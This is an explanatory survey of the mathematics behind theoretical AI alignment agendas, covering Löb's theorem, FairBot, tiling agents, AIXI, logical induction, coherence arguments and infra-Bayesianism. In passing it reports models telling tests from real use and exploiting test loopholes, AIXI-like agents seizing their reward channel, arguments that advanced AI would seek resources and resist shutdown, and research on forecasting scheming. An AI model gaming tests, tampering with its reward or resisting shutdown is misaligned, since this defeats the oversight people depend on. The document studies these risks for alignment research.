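# The mathematics needed for theoretical and formal AI alignment research

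## What does mathematics do in alignment research, and which basics are always assumed?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend and avoid harmful behaviour. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it for failures and change the training. Theoretical alignment research tries to prove results about AI systems or model them mathematically, using tools from many parts of mathematics, including probability, logic, linear algebra, complexity theory and algebraic geometry. Hardly anyone uses all of them. The field is divided into research agendas, which are programmes of work with their own questions, methods and mathematics, and a reader who knows one agenda well may be unable to follow the work in another.

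### Why some researchers want theorems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks today's methods for training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems. One concern is testing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

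In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British research funder ARIA, Dalrymple argues more generally that powerful systems can reach situations outside all human experience, where test results are a poor guide. One of his examples is Go. Programs that on average play far better than any human failed to detect when an opponent was about to capture a ring of their own stones, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat them by exploiting this fault.

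Vanessa Kosoy, who founded the learning-theoretic agenda (a programme to prove guarantees about agents using learning theory), argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that experimental data alone give little confidence about new domains, scales and architectures. A proof leaves doubt only about its assumptions, whereas an informal argument can contain errors at any step and leave assumptions unstated. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. Somebody still has to check that the real system satisfies the assumptions, and Dalrymple himself concedes that full formal verification of a general AI may be impossible.

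Researchers usually propose combining proofs with experiments. The alignment team at UK AISI sketches a safety case for each alignment proposal, leaving gaps for other researchers to fill. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe.

### Three uses of mathematics

Alignment researchers use mathematics to prove guarantees and impossibility results, to make vague concepts precise, and to predict or measure what real networks do.

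A guarantee is a theorem that a system behaves well under stated assumptions. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for working mathematicians, gives an example about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program named FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate. They also proved that FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements about the programs. No amount of testing could establish this for every possible opponent.

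Other guarantees allow exceptions. In debate, a method of supervision, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Some theorems about debate establish honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, that may not be enough in medicine, law or automated AI research, where a single error could do great harm.

Impossibility proofs can be very short. An example from Kosoy amounts to a choice between two doors. In one possible world, door A leads to a reward of 1 a day forever and door B leads to nothing; in the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in and cannot come back through a door. If it picks A with probability *p*, its average loss compared with the best choice is 1 − *p* a day in the first world and *p* a day in the second. Whatever *p* is, at least one of these losses is one half or more. So no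 agent, however intelligent, can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible in both worlds. A researcher who wants such a guarantee has to rule out irreversible mistakes or ask for something weaker.

People disagree about what an impossibility result excludes. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that nobody can work out an agent's goals from its behaviour alone, since the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Levine accepts that this is impossible without further assumptions, while Kosoy holds that one can ascribe goals from behaviour. The two positions are probably closer than they look, because whether one can infer goals depends on which further assumptions one allows.

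Making a concept precise is a different kind of work, and it often comes first, because nobody can prove a theorem about a "goal" or a "belief" until somebody has defined it. Levine sets out two definitions of an agent. The first, from economics, describes an agent that has probabilities for how the world is and a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events. The agent acts to maximize the average of that number. In the second, from neuroscience, the goal is itself a set of probabilities over what the agent would like to observe, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under those probabilities. For example, an agent that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C would find a lower one surprising, so it puts on a coat when it is cold. Any bounded utility function on observations can be translated into a goal of this second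 kind, so the two definitions overlap a good deal. They differ in how they treat information, which the second agent values in itself and the first values only as a means.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* expresses the hope that the right definition will make intractable problems in AI security approachable, as entropy did in information theory. A definition that fails to capture the intended concept is dangerous because the proofs built on it will still be valid. Levine imagines a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician meant. He also describes a recommender system whose designers want to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure time on the platform instead. Alignment research needs axioms and theorems that reflect something real, which is not a requirement in the classical picture of mathematics that *Agent foundations*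 describes.

A sceptic can also object that theories of idealised superintelligent agents make no predictions that can be tested on present systems. Agent foundations is the study of idealised agents, including how they reason about themselves, other agents and a world that contains them. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by researchers in this field, replies that theory can guide engineers without producing numbers. For example, programmers avoid a slow class of algorithm without counting its exact steps, and chaos theory gave forecasters a reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. These are good precedents, but they come from other fields. The same essay says there are no theorem-level answers to a question central to AI risk, which is how the future goes if a powerful agent maximises a slightly wrong utility function.

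Work on real networks is easier to check. Singular learning theory studies models in which many parameter settings give the same function, and it defines a number, the learning coefficient, that measures a model's effective complexity. Levine describes how researchers estimate a local version of this number while a network trains and see it jump at particular moments, as new internal structure forms. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small networks and its validation is preliminary, although researchers have used related estimators to pick out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. UK AISI would like theory to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, so that its developers could intervene before the harm and expense occur. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares this situation to steam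 power, where preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the engine.

### Which agenda draws on which subjects

The mathematical subjects needed vary widely between agendas. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes complexity theory, functional analysis, game theory and category theory. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is about incentives that steer strategic AI agents towards good outcomes, and needs little functional analysis.

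| Agenda | What it studies | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Idealised agents that reason about themselves and their world | Logic, computability, probability, decision theory |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, with infra-Bayesianism | Guarantees for agents that learn, including agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions | Probability, functional analysis, complexity theory, Markov decision processes |
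| Singular learning theory | Models in which many parameter settings give the same function | Bayesian statistics, real analysis, algebraic geometry |
| Interpretability | What a trained network represents and computes | Linear algebra, sparse recovery, representation theory |
| Deep learning theory | How training shapes a network | Differential equations, random matrices, statistical physics |
| Incentives, power-seeking and shutdown | What an agent gains from control | Markov decision processes, causal graphs |
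| Debate and backdoors | Supervision by a weaker judge; hidden behaviour | Complexity theory, cryptography, game theory |
| Natural latents and selection theorems | Shared abstractions; the structure that good performance requires | Probability, information theory |
| Cooperative AI | Outcomes among many AI systems and people | Game theory, mechanism design, logic |
| Categorical approaches | How systems combine into larger ones | Category theory |
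| Formal verification | Machine-checked proofs about systems | Logic, type theory |

A few basic ideas recur across these rows, and papers seldom explain them. The Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in alignment theory, expects students to know most of them on arrival. It also values mathematical maturity, which is the ability to read, judge and produce definitions and proofs in unfamiliar mathematics.

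### Probability and surprise

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A biased coin that lands heads three times in four has the distribution 0.75 for heads and 0.25 for tails. The expectation of a quantity is its average, with each value weighted by its probability. If a player wins £1 when this coin lands heads and loses £1 when it lands tails, the expectation of the player's winnings is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, or 50 pence a toss. When the outcomes form a continuum, integrals replace the sums.

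Suppose a coin is either fair or biased in this way, and an observer gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, called the prior, before the first toss. The coin lands heads. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The product is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for the biased coin and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair one, so the probability of bias rises to 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. This is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next toss.

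KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. Levine explains it through surprise. If an observer gives an outcome probability *s*, their surprise at seeing it is −log *s*, which is large for outcomes they thought unlikely. When the data really follow a distribution *r* and the observer believes *s*, the KL divergence is their average extra surprise, compared with somebody who believes *r*:

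KL(*r* ‖ *s*) = Σ *r*(*z*) log [ *r*(*z*) / *s*(*z*) ], summed over all outcomes *z*.

For the biased coin and an observer who thinks it fair, with logarithms to base 2, this comes to

0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.439 − 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits.

A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit to record each toss. The best code for the biased coin averages about 0.81 bits, so falsely believing the coin is fair wastes 0.19 bits per toss. Each toss also provides, on average, 0.19 bits of evidence against that belief. After 100 tosses, the evidence adds up to about 19 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly half a million to one.

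KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the coin is fair and the observer thinks it biased, the result is 0.21 bits instead of 0.19. Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn 0.19 bits into 0.13 nats.

### Networks, vectors and matrices

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds another vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

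A toy network with one parameter *w* predicts *w* × *x*. For a single example in which *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6, the squared-error loss is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 2, the loss is 4 and its slope is −8. A downhill step of 0.1 times the size of the slope moves *w* to 2.8 and reduces the loss to 0.16.

For a language model, the loss is the surprise of the token (word or word-fragment) that comes next. Levine shows that the average loss equals the KL divergence between human writing and the model's predictions, plus a constant that no training can reduce. The loss for the coin splits the same way. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, of which 0.81 bits come from the coin's own randomness and training can remove the other 0.19.

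The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 4) and (2, 1) give 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. For vectors of length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Interpretability researchers use it to measure how strongly a network's internal state points in a direction that stands for some concept.

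A square matrix turns most vectors but only stretches, shrinks or reverses some. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it doesn't turn. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. In training theory, the matrix often contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss in different directions, and an eigenvalue of zero means that small parameter changes in the corresponding direction hardly affect the loss.

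### Choices over time

A Markov decision process models sequential choice using states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In the partially observable version, which Levine uses for his definitions of agency, the agent gets only noisy observations of the true state.

For example, the owner of a machine can run it each day either fast, for a reward of 1 and a 10% chance that it breaks for good, or gently, for a reward of 0.6 and a 5% chance that it does. Let *V* be the expected total reward of a working machine under a given policy. Under "always fast", the owner collects 1 today and, with probability 0.9, faces the same situation tomorrow, so *V* = 1 + 0.9*V*, and *V* = 10. Under "always gentle", *V* = 0.6 + 0.95*V*, and *V* = 12, so the gentle policy is better. The difference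 of 2 is the fast policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true environment.

The value 10 is also a fixed point of the function 1 + 0.9*v*, meaning that the function returns it unchanged. If you start from 0 and apply the function repeatedly, the results (1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on) approach 10, and many algorithms compute the value of a policy in essentially this way. An equilibrium in a game is a fixed point too, since each player's strategy is already a best reply to the others'. In logic, sentences that refer to their own provability are a kind of fixed point, and the FairBot theorem relies on one.

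## How much logic and computability does agent foundations use?

Understanding most results in agent foundations requires one undergraduate course in mathematical logic and some basic computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute. Results on program cooperation and self-trust also require some provability logic, a specialised branch that few undergraduate courses cover. Utility theory requires hardly any logic.

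### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its statements and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can encode them as numbers, and "this number encodes a proof of φ" becomes a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write □φ for the statement that PA has a proof of φ. One can also encode programs as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what a program will do.

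Three rules govern □, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) groups them together as the Löb conditions:

1. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ.
2. PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ both hold, then so does □ψ.
3. PA proves that □φ implies □□φ.

The rules do not include "□φ implies φ", which says that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Most mathematicians believe this, but PA cannot prove it in general. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if PA proves "□φ implies φ", then PA also proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which φ is 0 = 1. It states that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

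Suppose PA proves that □φ implies φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "□ψ implies φ". Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such a self-referential sentence exists.

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does "□ψ implies φ", because PA proves the two equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ has one as well, by the third rule.
3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. So PA proves that □ψ implies □φ.
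4. By assumption □φ implies φ, so PA proves that □ψ implies φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and by the first rule it proves □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

A first logic course that covers the incompleteness theorems is enough preparation for this argument. Its steps are short, but most people have to read the argument several times.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

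*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about their opponents. One of them, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate. Searching for proofs avoids the problems with two simpler approaches. An earlier program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two versions with trivial differences in their code defect against each other. Simulating the opponent also fails, because two simulators would simulate each other forever.

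Given two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A. Likewise □A implies B. PA proves both facts from the source code.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half. So □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
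4. Chaining these together, PA proves that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate, though mutual betrayal might have seemed equally consistent before the proof. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. These programs cooperate only if they find a proof, and otherwise they betray. If a program instead betrays exactly when it can prove that its opponent will betray it, the same five steps show that two copies betray each other.

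FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with CooperateBot, which FairBot could betray without penalty because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues' improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent would betray DefectBot, a program that always betrays. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

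The extra axiom matters because of Gödel's theorem. FairBot betrays DefectBot because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot will cooperate. But PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a result would establish PA's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA+1 can prove that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists in PA. With this arrangement, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and FairBot, and betrays CooperateBot. If it used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

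One can define FairBot and PrudentBot with formulas in □ and the ordinary logical connectives. Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that self-referential formulas like these have a unique solution if every self-reference is inside a □. So the result of any match between two modal agents depends only on their formulas, and a computer can work it out. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a reading guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares gives the running time as quadratic. A reader who wants to prove new results in this area needs a book on provability logic as well as the first course.

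No modal agent is best in any simple sense, because for any two that behave differently, some third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it penalizes agents for correctly defecting against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proof searches might take intractably long. The paper notes that a FairBot that only checks proofs up to some maximum length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Andrew Critch worked out a version for agents with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Such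 results are harder to read because one has to keep track of the length of every proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem helps FairBots cooperate, but it makes it harder for an agent to trust its successor. A tiling agent is one that builds further agents with the same goals. *Tiling Agents*, a short reference entry, explains trust in this setting as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

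Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves the action safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will think of actions that the agent can't. It has to argue instead that whatever the successor does will be safe, because the successor acts only on a proof of safety. For each action *a*, this argument needs the step from "PA proves that *a* is safe" to "*a* is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that step only for actions it can already prove safe. If the designers instead add a general axiom that whatever the system proves is true, including what it proves using the new axiom, then by Löb's theorem the system proves every statement, including that every action is safe and that every action is unsafe.

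A parent agent with axioms stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA) can trust a successor that uses PA. But that successor's own successor must use a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), describes two ways to reduce the problem. One is to make the second agent a theorem-proving assistant and leave all action to the first. This works because the first agent can check a finished proof without needing any general claim about the assistant. The other, for a machine that rewrites its own code, is to restrict which parts it may change. Both give up much of the appeal of delegation.

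Progress since then has been partial. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), results on trusting a smarter successor cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any outcome above some threshold. The difficulty also extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and it offers two replacements.

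How much the obstacle matters depends on how people build AI. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with research on tiling agents, accepts that the obstacle is important for a system that improves itself to superintelligence. But the commenter would be more excited about research that assumes a fixed learning algorithm, because desirable properties might then be easier to prove. The distinction seems fair, since training today's neural networks doesn't require a proof before each update. The obstacle rules out one particular design for safe self-improvement but doesn't determine what other systems will do.

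### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

An early result in computability theory is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A similar argument shows why no computer can run the best-known model of ideal prediction.

In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, an observer sees a sequence of bits and predicts each one before it arrives. The hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing the sequence. A program that is *k* bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−*k*), so simpler explanations start with more weight, and the observer updates the weights by Bayes's rule as bits arrive. If a *k*-bit program produces the data, the observer's probability for the data is at least 2^(−*k*), so their total surprise never exceeds *k* bits, however long the sequence is.

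Suppose some program, *P*, could compute these predictions. One could then write an environment that runs *P* at each step and outputs whichever bit *P* rates as less likely. *P* gives that bit a probability of at most one half, so it incurs at least 1 bit of surprise at every step, and an infinite total. But this environment is itself a program of finite length, so Solomonoff's observer would incur only a finite total. Therefore *P* does not compute Solomonoff's predictions.

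AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. At each step the agent receives an input that includes a reward and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all programs that could be its environment. AIXI is also uncomputable, but it is useful as a definition of what an ideal learner would do, much as a full search of the game tree defines perfect chess.

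AIXI has a more serious fault as a model of a real agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that Solomonoff and Hutter place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel. A real agent is part of the world and is computed by it. Its hypotheses should be the possible worlds that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein ask what that set is and what prior to put on it. AIXI cannot consider a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein also object that AIXI's reward is part of what it observes, so a very capable agent of this type would probably seize control of its input channel instead of solving problems in the world.

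An introductory computability course covers the arguments above. Proving theorems about AIXI takes measure-theoretic probability as well.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then it is a 7 in every consistent world where 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability then require an observer to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated it.

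*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces those laws with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell its share. Traders bet against the reasoner while a separate process slowly publishes theorems.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible loss grows until a proof appears. After that, each new share earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so the trader's profit can grow without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and must be worth at least $10 together.

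A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, where an efficient trader is one that can compute its trades for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any set of axioms that a program can list.

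Many other properties follow, and the proofs usually describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high, earning at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. The market learns patterns long before its prices converge. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, it comes to price "the *n*th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

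The results on self-reference are the most relevant to the Löbian obstacle. For any length one can compute, a logical inductor for PA comes to assign high probability to PA having no proof of a contradiction shorter than that length, yet its probability that PA is consistent never approaches 0 or 1. It also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, if it conditions on later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 95% now. This self-trust is weaker than proof and holds only approximately and after enough time, but it doesn't lead to contradiction.

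Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute-force search and has no method for choosing which questions are worth working on. There is also no general way to calculate how long it will take to give good answers. A computable bound on how long the prices of provable sentences take to approach $1 would give a method for deciding which sentences are provable, and no such method exists.

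### Where the fixed points come in

Building a logical inductor requires finding prices at which traders cannot profit, even though the traders choose their trades after seeing the prices. This is a fixed-point problem. For example, a trader could buy one share of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents, and sell one share otherwise. The trader profits at every price, because the sentence is true when the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise.

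So Garrabrant and colleagues allow only strategies that vary continuously with the price. For example, a trader might buy 1 − 2*p* shares at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. Their construction adds the number of shares the trader wants to the price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The adjusted price is *p* + (1 − 2*p*) = 1 − *p*, which equals *p* when *p* is one half. At that price the trader neither buys nor sells.

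With many sentences, the prices form a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. At that point, the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it cannot gain. The full algorithm combines all efficient traders, each with a budget, into one trader. On day *n*, the algorithm finds approximate prices that let this trader gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, so the trader's total gain never reaches $1.

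Gödel's diagonal lemma and the theorem about modal agents also give fixed points, but in logic instead of geometry. This helps explain why Scott Garrabrant advises newcomers to learn fixed-point theorems. A reader needs only basic logic and the idea of polynomial time to understand the definition of a logical inductor, but also needs some analysis to follow the construction. The paper's appendix has almost fifty pages of further proofs.

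### Utility and the coherence dispute

Decision theory uses much less logic. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
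- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a *p* chance of X to a *p* chance of Y when the alternative is the same lottery Z in both cases, for any *p* between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

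The agent's choices determine its utilities. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst 0. A third outcome has a utility of 0.7 if the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The proof takes patience but needs no mathematics beyond school algebra.

Many people in AI safety have drawn a stronger conclusion from theorems like this. The coherence argument starts from the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave an agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. For example, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and return it to the option it started with. The next step is that sufficiently advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore maximise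 expected utility. People then argue that such an AI would seek resources and resist shutdown.

Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first step in general. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can face certain loss, but they don't constrain the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

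Completeness is the key assumption. Thornley's example is an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference even with the dollar added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

An agent with gaps in its preferences seems exploitable. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are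 transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices.

One critic, in a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, compared the title's claim to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Thornley answered that he was using earlier authors' definition of a coherence theorem, and on that definition he seems to be right. People normally state Arrow's assumptions along with his theorem, whereas coherence arguments have often omitted the completeness assumption.

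A weaker version of the coherence argument survives. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that advanced AI need not satisfy the axioms, but finds some pressure towards satisfying them, because violations can lead an agent to lose things it values. This is plausible for circular preferences, but less plausible for gaps in preferences if an agent can avoid the losses by following Thornley's policy.

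Rohin Shah raises a different objection, that knowing an agent maximises expected utility may tell us little about its behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes his starting point, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches maximises a utility function that values those exact twitches. To predict that an AI will seek resources, we also need to assume something about what its utility function values.

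An agent that maximises expected utility can even make dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* makes this point about Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. When every state of the world has probability zero, an improvement in just one state leaves expected utility unchanged. Suppose a computer picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. One ticket pays £1 whatever the number, and a second pays the same plus a bonus if the number is exactly one half. The second ticket dominates the first, but they have the same expected value, so an agent that maximises expected utility may take either.

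### Are the problems too general?

Some researchers complain that many problems in agent foundations are either intractable or ill-defined. Rice's theorem supports the charge of intractability. It says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. "This agent never takes a harmful action" is such a property, once somebody has defined harm. People who work on computability usually make progress by choosing a class of programs with more structure, such as modal agents. No method can predict the outcome of every match between arbitrary programs, but the outcome of a match between modal agents is quick to calculate. However, the class excludes even some very simple programs, such as the one that cooperates only with its exact copy.

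Other problems lack a clear statement. Soares describes a universe and an agent inside it, both of which are deterministic programs. The agent will output exactly one action. To choose well, it should compare what would happen if it output each of the others, but it is a mathematical fact that it outputs none of them. In ordinary logic a false assumption implies everything, so "if the agent outputs Two, the result is good" and "if the agent outputs Two, the result is bad" are both true whenever the agent outputs something else. Researchers have to decide what such conditionals should mean before they can prove theorems about them. Soares wrote that nobody yet knew how to identify the agent's best action, even with full knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power.

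## What does infra-Bayesianism need beyond ordinary probability?

AIXI's hypotheses cannot include a world that contains AIXI, and ordinary Bayesian learners have a milder version of the same problem. Their guarantees hold only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, a condition learning theorists call realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed within the learning-theoretic agenda, is a theory of learning and decision for the non-realizable case. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions.

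The central idea of infra-Bayesianism needs only school-level probability. General theorems about agents that act indefinitely need measure theory, topology and functional analysis. Much of the recent work is about simpler repeated choices and uses more linear algebra, optimisation and statistics.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) describes an agent that watches coin tosses and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, Bayes's rule gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If the coin has a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the probability converges to one half, which is wrong but the best approximation available.

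Now suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen 5 heads in 7 tosses, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 0.67, just before eight tails in a row. After the eight tails, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or 0.65, just before sixteen heads. Its predictions never converge, and each run of bad predictions lasts longer than the one before.

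A designer could add this pattern to the agent's hypotheses, but not an exact description of the world, because the world contains the agent and the description would need more computation than the agent has. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the problem for two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in the class may itself lie outside the class. If so, at least one player faces an opponent their hypotheses exclude. Finding a natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem, and it is still open.

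A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner need not be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose a hidden function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but one query about a fully connected network reveals which function it is. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that a hypothesis class we could write down and feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the universe.

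### Credal sets and the worst case

An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red. The probability of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 0.25. The observer's uncertainty within this range is Knightian (after the economist Frank Knight), meaning they have no basis for turning it into probabilities. They can represent it by the set of all distributions that give red a probability in this range.

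This is a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A closed set includes its endpoints, and a convex set includes every mixture of its members. Credal sets come from an older field, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) introduces.

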